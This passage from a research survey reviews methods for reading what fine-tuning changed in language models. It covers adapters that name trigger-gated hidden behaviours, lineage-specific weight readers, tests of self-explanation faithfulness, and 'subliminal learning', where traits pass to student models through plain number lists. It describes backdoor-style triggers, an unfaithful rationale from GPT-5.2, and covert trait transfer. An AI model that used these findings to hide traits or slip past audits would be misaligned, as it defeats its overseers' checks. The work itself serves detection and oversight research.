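This robustness is also a reason for caution, because the signal may be unnaturally strong if a little training on one subject can drown out an entire chat-training process. Minder and colleagues argue that it is a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. As evidence, they reset the average-difference direction to its value in the base model. The copies then did worse on the fine-tuning texts, and two of the three models they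 tested did better on ordinary text.

Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. One web text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced them substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. The models still learned the false facts, but less thoroughly, especially the smallest Llama. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace that this method could find.

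The results therefore apply best to a copy trained only on one narrow subject. A disposition would probably be harder to find by averaging if the model picked it up during broad training, or if a developer deliberately mixed the data that trained it with other data. Crosscoders may help in these cases because they can separate many features instead of reducing the difference to a single average.

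The averaging method outperformed a verbalizer, the NLA, in one direct comparison. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave agents the output of one method or the other for three copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Agents given the averaging output received an average grade of 3.55, compared with 2.67 for those given the NLA's output and 1.80 for an agent that could only talk to the models. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the format of the text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject only in passing, so the agent tended to miss the subject.

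### A model that describes its own weight change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made the fine-tuned copy itself the reader. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a second LoRA addition, called an adapter, that can be attached to any copy of one base model $M$. If $M_i$ is a copy with a known change, $q$ a question about the change and $y_i$ the right answer, the adapter $A$ minimises

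$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_{M_i \oplus A}\big(y_i \mid q\big)$$

where $\oplus$ means attaching the adapter to the model. Each training example is a whole fine-tuned model, so the researchers had to make thousands of them.

The first test used 4,760 copies, each with a rank-one change that made it bring up one topic, but only after a trigger. For example, one copy mentioned the NBA in its answers if the message began with a code starting with 432, and otherwise behaved normally. The adapter was trained on all but 100 of the copies and then had to name the topics of those 100.

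The adapter's answers for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Asking the copies directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as someone who knew the trigger and used it in all 20 questions. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character that did not appear in its training.

The adapter was trained only on rank-one changes, but it could also describe changes of higher rank and some copies in which fine-tuning had altered all the weights. These results were strong for Gemma3-4B and noticeably weaker for Qwen3-4B.

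In the second test, each copy had learned to write news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. It did this well too, but an adapter trained for one task was almost useless for the other, as these scores for Qwen3-4B show:

| | Copies with a hidden topic | Copies trained on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
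| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Even with nearly the same weights as the target, the reader could therefore give a general account of it only if the adapter had trained on the right kind of change. Goel and colleagues suspect that larger and more varied training sets would help, but they haven't shown this.

The adapter never found the triggers either. When Goel and colleagues trained it to report the first three digits of the code, it got none of the 100 test cases right for any of the five models they tried. They suggest that a trigger may be harder to recover than a behaviour, because the reader has to work backwards from a detector to the text that activates it. In the cat example, the condition is easy to see in the weight difference because $a$ corresponds to a single labelled coordinate. In a real model, $a$ is a direction deep inside the network, and many different texts could produce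 an activation along it. A reader trying to judge another AI's goals might therefore learn what the model would do without learning when it would do it.

It is also unclear whether the adapter reads weights at all. It runs as part of the changed model, so it could instead be responding to unusual activations, as the activation-difference methods do.

### Reading raw weights within one family tree

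In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) trained networks that take another model's weights as input, without running that model. They group models into model trees, each made up of one original model and everything fine-tuned from it, directly or through intermediate copies. Two models with the same architecture belong to different trees if they started from different weights.

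Their simplest experiment comes close to isolating the effect of lineage. They trained two groups of 500 small image classifiers, all with the same architecture. Each classifier learned to recognise 25 kinds of object chosen at random from a list of 50. In the first group, every classifier started from the same model, which had been trained briefly on other images. In the second, each started from its own random weights. They then tested whether a linear reader could predict from a classifier's weights which 25 kinds it had learned.

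The reader was right 84.4% of the time for the first group and 50.2% for the second, where chance is 50%. Sharing an architecture, a task and the same pool of images did not help the reader without a common starting point. The shared training was only one pass through the data. Since the second group didn't share random starting weights, the experiment can't show whether that training was necessary or whether identical starting weights would have been enough.

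Examples from other trees made the reader worse. Horwitz and colleagues started with one tree, gradually added models from three more, and tested the reader on the first tree each time:

| Trees in the training set | Number of models | Accuracy on the first tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 700 | 75.2% |
| 3 | 1,050 | 68.6% |
| 4 | 1,400 | 72.4% |

A linear reader gives each position in the weights file a fixed meaning, so reordering a model's units is enough to make it fail. Its failure on unrelated models shows that this kind of reader only works on models with a common ancestor, but it doesn't show that unrelated weights are unreadable. Other researchers have designed readers that ignore the order of the units. Horwitz and colleagues tried one on larger vision models, but it did little better than chance.

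They therefore built a separate reader for each tree. Their method, ProbeX, passes learned vectors through one of the target's weight matrices and predicts from the results. It was between 70% and 89% accurate at identifying which kinds of object larger classifiers had learned. Three of the four trees in this test used the same vision transformer design, but each still had its own reader.

ProbeX also worked on copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned on five to ten pictures of one kind of object. It matched a copy's weights to the name of the object 89.8% of the time when choosing among 30 kinds absent from its training data, and about half the time when choosing among 150.

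ProbeX can't read models from a tree (a base model and its descendants) that it hasn't trained on, but training a new reader takes less than ten minutes once enough labelled copies exist. Finding the right reader is easy, because models from one tree have such similar weights that simple clustering sorted them without error. Of roughly 250,000 models on Hugging Face with a known base model, half belonged to just 20 trees. A reader trained on a few popular trees could therefore cover many of the models in them. So far, though, this kind of reader has only identified the subjects models were trained on, not their goals.

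### The claim of a universal weight subspace

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that models with the same architecture end up using much the same small set of directions in weight space, whatever their starting weights or training data. This appears to contradict the dependence on ancestry. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B.

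Their method stacks the same weight matrix from many models, subtracts an average $\mu$, and looks for a few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. In the simplest case, model $m$'s matrix becomes

$$W^{(m)} \approx \mu + U\,C^{(m)}$$

The models all share the directions in $U$, and only $C^{(m)}$ differs between them. If $U$ has few columns, a reader could ignore most of the space the weights might occupy.

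Much of this evidence comes from related models. The 500 Mistral additions all modify one base model, so they show that different fine-tuning runs change that model in similar directions. The 50 LLaMA models are probably related too, since pretraining an eight-billion-parameter model 50 times would be extremely expensive.

When applied to full weights, the method could find a shared subspace among models fine-tuned from the same base even if their fine-tuning had nothing in common. It subtracts an average for each feature, not for each individual weight, so most of the base model's weights remain. Fifty lightly modified copies of one model would then have similar main directions simply because they are still nearly the same model.

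The collections trained from scratch are a better test. Kaushik and colleagues report the same pattern in ResNet-50 image classifiers and some image generators. This would be surprising in directions that depend on the order of the units, since that order varies randomly between runs. Their theory doesn't explain the pattern, because it shows when researchers can estimate a shared subspace accurately from many models, not that a small one exists. Its link to weights also assumes that all the models started from the same weights. They call the theory motivation rather than proof of universality.

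Even if the subspace is universal, it might not help a reader much. Two unrelated networks could use the same weight directions for different purposes, just as two SAEs can span the same space with different features, so the reader would still have to learn what each model's $C^{(m)}$ means. The hypothesis also doesn't cover reading across architectures, because Kaushik and colleagues had no way to compare the subspaces of models with different architectures.

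## Models trained to explain their own and other models' internals

Goel and colleagues' adapter ran inside the model it described, so their results can't show how well a different model would have done. The most direct way to find out is to train several models to explain the same target and compare their explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this to test the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain the same internals.

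These experiments train the reader model and leave the target model unchanged, so even a "self-explaining" reader is a fine-tuned copy describing the original model.

### Five readers for one target

The main target was Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues took directions from SAEs that other researchers had trained on this model, along with published descriptions of what each direction responds to. They trained the reader to produce the description when given a direction in place of a token's vector and a question about what the direction encodes. When the reader was Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-70B, they added a projection, a linear map that converts the target's vectors into vectors the reader can use. The projection started with random values and was trained along with the rest of the reader.

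A judge model compared the readers' descriptions of SAE features they had not seen with the published descriptions. Ordinary activations have no published descriptions, so the researchers used a simulator, a language model that reads the description and predicts how strongly each token in a text will activate the direction. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the target's real responses, multiplied by 100. The researchers also used the simulator for differences between activations on two nearly identical prompts.

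| Reader | SAE features (judge) | Full activations (simulator) | Activation differences (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
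| No reader, description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained copy of the target, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The target's own copy did no better than Llama-3-8B, and only slightly better than the instruction-trained version on the two simulator tests. Scores dropped much more with the other readers, mostly on full activations, where Qwen scored less than half as much as the copy and did worse than looking up the most similar training feature. On SAE features, Qwen was only about six points behind the copy.

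All the readers were trained only on SAE features, so the tests on full activations and differences also measure how well the readers generalize to new kinds of vectors. The related readers generalized far better than the unrelated ones.

Some of the published descriptions are wrong, which makes small gaps on the SAE test hard to interpret. A person checked 100 of the reader's descriptions that received the lowest mark and blamed the reader for only about 27% of them, not counting features too rarely active to describe well. One feature's published description mentioned technical computing terms, but the reader had correctly described the feature as responding to phrases that express a contrast, such as "rather than".

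Li and colleagues repeated the SAE test with Gemma-2-9B as the target. A copy of Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, and the instruction-trained Gemma scored 57.1. They think the abilities this last model gained from instruction training outweighed any mismatch with the target. The result contradicts a literal reading of the privileged access hypothesis, since a different model explained the target best, but it still fits the broader idea that related models explain a target better than unrelated ones.

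Related readers also needed less training data, so relatedness matters most when labelled examples are scarce. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, the Llama copy scored about 44 on full activations, which was 89% of its final score. Qwen scored about 10, which was 46% of its much lower final score. On the two measures for SAE features, the copy reached 71% and 80% of its final scores, and Qwen reached 35% and 24%.

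The five readers did not include a model with the target's architecture and training data but different initial random weights. Llama-3-8B and the target, also a Llama, almost certainly share ancestor weights. Their activations at the same positions were 97% similar without any translation, compared with 0.1% for Qwen and the target, and separately initialized models would not line up this closely. The experiment is good evidence that shared lineage helps a reader, but it can't show whether a shared architecture would help without shared lineage.

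### Predicting the effect of a change

A reader can describe a feature without knowing how the target uses it, so Li and colleagues also trained readers to predict how specific changes would affect a target's answers.

One task used activation patching. For example, the target model has to complete "Paris is the capital of" with a country from a short list. The researchers replace its activation at one token, across a block of layers, with the activation from "Rome is the capital of", and check whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The reader model receives the text, the inserted activation and its location, and has to predict the result.

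In the other task, input ablation, the target receives a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the reader must predict what the target would answer without the hint. The reader receives only text in this task.

The table shows the percentage of predictions that were exactly right:

| Target | Reader | Patching | Patching without the activation | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
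| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | – | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | – | 56.7 |

In all four comparisons, a copy of the target model predicted the target better than the other model did. Training was essential, since an untrained Qwen correctly predicted only 5.0% of its own patching results and 8.9% of its input ablation results.

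The column without the activation shows results for readers trained without seeing the inserted vector. Qwen predicted its own patching results better without this vector than Llama predicted them with it, and Llama likewise predicted its own results better without the vector than Qwen did with it. More than half of the gap between the readers remained in each case, so much of a model's advantage in predicting its own results on this task can't come from being better at reading activations.

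### Two sources of the advantage

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model explaining itself has an advantage in experiments like these because it already computes in its own representational space, while a different model first has to align the target's activations with its own. They see this advantage as a consequence of how the models work, not as evidence of introspection.

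The results for Llama-3.1-70B support this. Li and colleagues pre-trained its projection as a translator by fitting it to both models' activations for the same web text, which raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. If the advantage came from a special ability to inspect oneself, a better projection should not help Llama-3.1-70B, a different model from the target, and Llama-3-8B should not match the target's own copy.

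The 70B model still scored well below the copy, so there may be other causes, such as a linear map losing some of the information. Qwen's projection always started from random values, so its score of 21.1 probably understates what an unrelated reader can do.

The way the projection learns may also explain why full activations were so much harder for the reader than SAE features. During training, the projection only has to turn each feature into a vector that the reader can learn to recognise, even if that vector doesn't resemble the reader's own representation of the feature. A full activation combines many features, so the reader would receive a mixture of unfamiliar vectors. Pre-training the projection should help most with such mixtures, and the 70B model's score did nearly triple on full activations, compared with a rise of about a sixth on SAE features.

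Shared coordinates can't explain the advantage on input ablation, because the reader receives no activations. Suppose the correct answer is D, but Qwen answers B when given B as a hint and C without the hint. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen still has most of Qwen's knowledge and makes many of the same mistakes, so it can answer the question itself, get C, and report that. Llama may get D and wrongly predict that Qwen would too. Llama can learn from training how often Qwen follows hints, but not what Qwen would answer to every new question.

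Similar behaviour is therefore the most likely source of the advantage on this task. It would also explain why each model predicted its own patching results fairly well without the activation. If this is right, any reader that tends to give the same answers as the target should do well, whether or not the two models are related. Li and colleagues could not check this because they tested only one other reader for each target.

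Singh and colleagues discuss the same idea in connection with Binder and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour. These models predicted it better than other models with the same information did. Binder and colleagues note that a model could do this by simulating itself, computing the answer it would give and then reporting some property of that answer.

The behavioural advantage matters little to a reader that has the target's weights, because it can run the target with and without the hint. Li and colleagues found the correct answers for their training data this way. Different coordinates are a bigger obstacle for such a reader, but a good translator can reduce it.

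### Explaining behaviour in words

Models also explain their answers in ordinary conversation, without special training or access to activations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations are more informative when they come from the model that gave the answer.

In one of their examples, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first would decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers calculate how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation provides:

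$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it adds 10 of the 30 percentage points still available, so the NSG is 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. They then replaced each model's explanation with one from another family, written by a model that had given the same answer to the original question. These are the averages for the top three models in each family:

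| Family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models explained themselves better than models from other families did, but the advantage was small, with explanations from other families providing 88% to 95% of the benefit. Part of the difference may come from a model's access to the reasoning it wrote before answering, although the Gemma models write none and still had an advantage. The comparison didn't include other models from the same family, so it doesn't show whether they would explain a model as well as it explains itself.

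Self-explanations can also be badly wrong. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas like this, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes.

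Other tests found no advantage from self-knowledge. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models to judge sentences and compared the judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. According to Singh and colleagues, Song and colleagues argued in a later paper that beating one other model is too weak a test. In their view, a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

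According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person had random preferences, such as how much the size of a flat matters compared with its price. The training data contained the choices but not the preferences. When asked about the preferences, the fine-tuned models gave reports that had a correlation of about 0.5 with the preference weights that drove their choices. The original models' reports had almost no correlation with those preference weights, even though the original models were close relatives of the fine-tuned ones.

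Experiments with Taboo models suggest that a model might be able to identify what later training added to a copy of itself if it reads the copy's activations. It can't do this by only answering questions.

### A reader for several families

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) appears to contradict Li and colleagues' results on activations. Its readers described activations from other model families about as well as those from their own.

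The method uses an adapter to convert one activation from the target into a series of vectors, which the reader receives in place of tokens. The researchers first trained the adapter alone, on about 469,000 short texts, by having the reader reproduce each text up to the point where the activation came from. They then trained the adapter and a LoRA addition to the reader on about 950,000 questions and answers about texts that the reader was not shown. Questions included what profession a person in the text had and what the text was about.

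The scores below use BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer:

| Target | Reader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | 0.388 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 0.344 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Qwen3-4B | 0.377 |

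Qwen3-4B scored higher on every model from another family than on itself. For Llama, a larger Qwen was slightly better than Llama's own copy. Differences this small mean little on their own, and larger targets may store more about a text. Across several targets, self-reading usually had a small lead over reading by Qwen3-4B, but the researchers considered the two largely comparable.

They also tested whether a reader's skill depends on the model it was trained to read. They froze the LoRA weights that Qwen3-4B had learned while reading Llama and trained only a new adapter for Qwen's own activations. This scored 0.347, compared with 0.344 after full training on those activations. The reverse transfer, from Qwen to Llama, scored 0.346, compared with 0.369 after full training on Llama.

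The new reader also did well against earlier methods in which a model reads only its own activations. One of these, Activation Oracles (Karvonen et al., 2025), trains a model to answer questions about activations inserted into it. In the same tests, an Activation Oracle scored 0.362 for Llama and 0.234 for Qwen3-4B. So a reader from another family did about as well on Llama as a model trained to read its own activations.

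### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Li and colleagues | *Universal Activation Verbalizer* |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader describes | What makes a direction active | What the input text said |
| Vectors used in training | SAE features | Full activations |
| Vectors used in testing | SAE features, full activations and differences | Full activations |
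| How a reader from another family receives them | Through a linear map, usually random at first | Through a network with about 241 million parameters, trained first on text |
| What the score compares | Descriptions with published ones, or predicted with real responses | Answers with reference answers |

The two studies' results are closer where their experimental designs are closer. Li and colleagues trained their readers on SAE feature vectors. On vectors of this kind, readers from other model families did nearly as well as a copy of the target model. But they did much worse than the copy on full activations, which they had not seen in training. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trained its readers on almost a million questions about full activations.

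The adapters also differ in size. A linear map between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B has about 17 million entries for each layer, so the network in the later study is roughly 14 times as large. Its initial training on text served the same purpose as the pre-trained projection for the 70B model, and skipping it lowered every measure of answer quality. With enough data and a good adapter, an unrelated reader can apparently recover much of what a related reader recovers easily.

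The extra training can take less compute for a small unrelated reader than for a large model reading itself. Training a 12-billion-parameter model to read itself took 7.1 GPU-hours per pass through the first stage and 26.5 per pass through the second. A 4-billion-parameter reader took 2.7 and 11.6, and predicted the answers only slightly less well.

A reader's score also depends on the kind of question. A reader trained only on classifying and summarising texts scored 0.143 on questions about facts. Further training on facts raised this to 0.366 but lowered its score on the original tasks from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on all the tasks together avoided most of this loss. Like Goel and colleagues' adapters, these readers are good at the kinds of questions they were trained on, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would answer questions about a target's goals.

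### Reading the model or reading the text

The most important difference between the studies may be what the questions are about. A reader can answer a question about someone's profession by recovering the input text from the activation and reading it. Models that process the same passage all store much of its content, so the reader's relationship to the target need not matter much. Li and colleagues' simulator test instead measures which tokens activate a particular direction in the target.

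*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised the general objection that verbalizers may mainly reconstruct the input, in which case their descriptions reveal little about how the target processes it. Such descriptions would also be of little use to a reader that runs the target, because that reader supplies the input itself. It would need descriptions of what the target concluded from the text or intended to do next.

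The objection applies strongly to *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, because its first training stage consists of reconstructing text and its later questions are all about the text's content. When the researchers removed the adapter but kept the reader's LoRA addition, the reader could still answer many classification questions but did much worse on facts and summaries. The answers therefore depend on information in the activations, but that information could still be the input text. The same objection applies to Kim and colleagues' translated NLA descriptions, because the test covered only properties of the text.

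One way to check is to try the same task with the input alone. Singh and colleagues did this for an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025). In that experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was given a series of sentences, each labeled by where the model's own activation for it fell along a chosen direction, and then had to label new sentences. Success looked like evidence that the model had access to its own activations.

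Simple classifiers that saw only the initial vectors for the words did as well as the model on directions along which the activations varied most. Other directions came from probes trained to detect whether a sentence described unethical behaviour, which the model could have judged from the sentences themselves. When Singh and colleagues trained these probes on shuffled labels, the directions no longer had an obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. Sharing coordinates with a target is therefore not enough to read its internals, since even the target could not use an arbitrary direction in its own activations without further training.

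A stronger test of a verbalizer gives different target models the same text, because a verbalizer that only reconstructs text would describe all the targets alike. Torrielli and colleagues' Taboo experiment meets this standard, since its verbalizers named different words for identical text. Li and colleagues' input ablation task also separates the targets, since Qwen and Llama can answer the same question differently, but the models trained to explain them receive no activations.

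Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' original results with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are also hard to explain as text reconstruction. The cause of the misbehaviour that their AI agents uncovered was in the target's training, not in the prompts. The rabbit example is weaker evidence, because few words rhyme with "grab it" and a verbalizer might have guessed the ending from the first line. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target, so neither result shows how well an unrelated model would have done.

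NLA descriptions tend to identify an activation without explaining it, and this could also be worse when both halves of the NLA are copies of one model, because they start with the same associations between words and activations. For example, a phrase about rabbits might help the reconstructor for reasons unrelated to rabbits. A related pair could then score better on reconstruction than an unrelated pair without describing the target more accurately.

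## Hidden traits that pass more easily between related models

A language model can pass a preference to a copy of itself through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first described this effect in 2025, calling it subliminal learning, and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. The effect is much weaker, or absent, between most unrelated models.

### A preference hidden in numbers

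In the experiment, the researchers give a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (instructions placed before every conversation) to love owls. They have the teacher continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the system prompt. After this training, it names the owl as its favourite animal more often.

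*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with a rank-one LoRA addition.

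Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, got much the same result when they trained Qwen on numbers from OLMo and OLMo on numbers from Qwen. The table shows how often each student named the teacher's favourite animal:

| Teacher's favourite | Qwen before | Qwen after OLMo's numbers | OLMo before | OLMo after Qwen's numbers |
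|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

A skill can also pass between copies. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen model that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A second copy of Qwen, trained only on the first model's answers to unrelated instructions, became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters. Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.5% after training on the first model's answers and 9.3% after training on answers from a Qwen without the skill.

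### Why the same starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and some extra "ghost" outputs with no task, and all of them depend on the same hidden layers. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, and its ghost outputs change only because the hidden layers change. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. It then recognises digits far better than chance, although its training included no digits or labels.

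Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this when the changes are small. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the proof. Both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher moves to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Let $z$ be the outputs that the student will copy, and let the matrix $J$ hold the rate at which each output changes with each weight. For a small $\Delta$,

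$$z(\theta_0+\Delta) - z(\theta_0) \approx J\Delta$$

The student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size $\eta$, its weights change by

$$\delta \approx \eta\,J^\top J\Delta$$

The inner product of the two changes shows whether the student moves toward the teacher:

$$\Delta\cdot\delta \approx \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

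This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the copied outputs at all, whatever those outputs contain. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step that reduced some error, $\Delta$ points in a direction that reduces that error, so the student's step reduces it too.

Suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The trait equals $w_1$, and the output that the student copies is $w_1+2w_2$. Both models start at (0, 0), and the teacher moves to (1, 0), which raises its output to 1. With a step size of 0.1, the student moves to (0.1, 0.2), so its trait also rises. In a student with different random weights, the same output might be $2w_2-w_1$. That student would raise its output by moving to (−0.1, 0.2), and its trait would fall.

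The theorem covers only the first step from a shared start. Zhang and Chen found that students of small networks learned more as the teacher moved further from the starting weights, but less once it had moved very far. Sharing starting weights is also not always enough, because the copied outputs have to reflect the trait. In another of their experiments, networks learned to classify both digits and clothing, and the teacher then learned to confuse trousers with sandals. Students started from the same weights as the teacher did and copied only its digit outputs. Small convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, passed on essentially none of the confusion, while narrow networks of a simpler type passed on about 41% of it.

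The theorem also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest why such transfer should be hard. They argue that a model with a preference for owls produces certain numbers more often mostly because of accidental connections in its weights, and that a student model can link those numbers to owls only if it has the same accidental connections.

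To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If the numbers depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that accidental connections are the only cause.

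### Changing one shared property at a time

Tang and colleagues tested which shared property matters using Pythia and OLMo models whose training histories differ in known ways. They used their own retrained models for the Pythia pairs with the same data order but different starting weights, because the released models had the wrong starting weights.

They fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then trained students on 10,000 number lists from each teacher. They measured how much more probability a student gave the animal than a control student did. They trained the control the same way, but on numbers from the teacher's base model before fine-tuning.

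| Models | What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median rise among those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia-160M | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia-160M | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo-1B | Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
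| OLMo-1B | Starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo-1B | Training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo-1B | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia-160M and 410M | Family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | Similar tokenizers, but not architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits still transferred after every change, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. The effect was much larger within one model than between any two models.

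The medians cover only successful runs, meaning those whose student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models. Tang and colleagues left out the other runs because they wanted to know whether transfer was possible at all. They tried many training settings for each pair, most of which produced no clear transfer between different models, so an average over all the runs could have hidden the few that worked.

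Some runs would pass this test by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the treatment and control labels 20,000 times. Among Pythia pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order, 5,010 runs passed. Only about 5% of the shuffles produced more than 586 passes, so luck alone can't explain the result.

The 0.8-point median for these pairs leaves out the 81% of runs that failed, so the typical run almost certainly transferred less. For pairs of the same model, the median leaves out only 3%. The gap between related and unrelated models is therefore probably wider than the difference between the medians. Unrelated pairs can still occasionally show large effects. The best run among the Pythia pairs that shared neither property raised the animal's probability by 61.1 points.

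Small differences between the medians are hard to interpret because each pair of models is compared with its own best control. The Pythia pairs that shared only data order had a higher median than the pairs that shared neither property, but they succeeded slightly less often.

Even the fall from 35.3 to 6.0 may not be due to data order. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the original starting weights and data order, but on different hardware. Transfer between this model and the original was only about as strong as transfer between models with the same starting weights but different data orders. Small differences probably built up during training, as they did in the faulty released models. Transfer seems to depend most on whether teacher and student began as the same finished model.

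OLMo pairs that shared starting weights did no better than pairs that shared nothing. Pairs that shared training text did somewhat better, although the differences were only about a point. Starting weights may therefore matter less in general than they appear to in the Pythia figures.

Swapping teacher and student could greatly change how well a trait passed between two models, even when they had the same size and architecture. Tang and colleagues also tested checkpoints from one training run and found that some were better teachers than students. Weak transfer between two models may therefore reflect a poor teacher or a poor student as well as a distant relationship.

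These models are small. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. Training barely affected this ability in the OLMo students. Feng and colleagues also found transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

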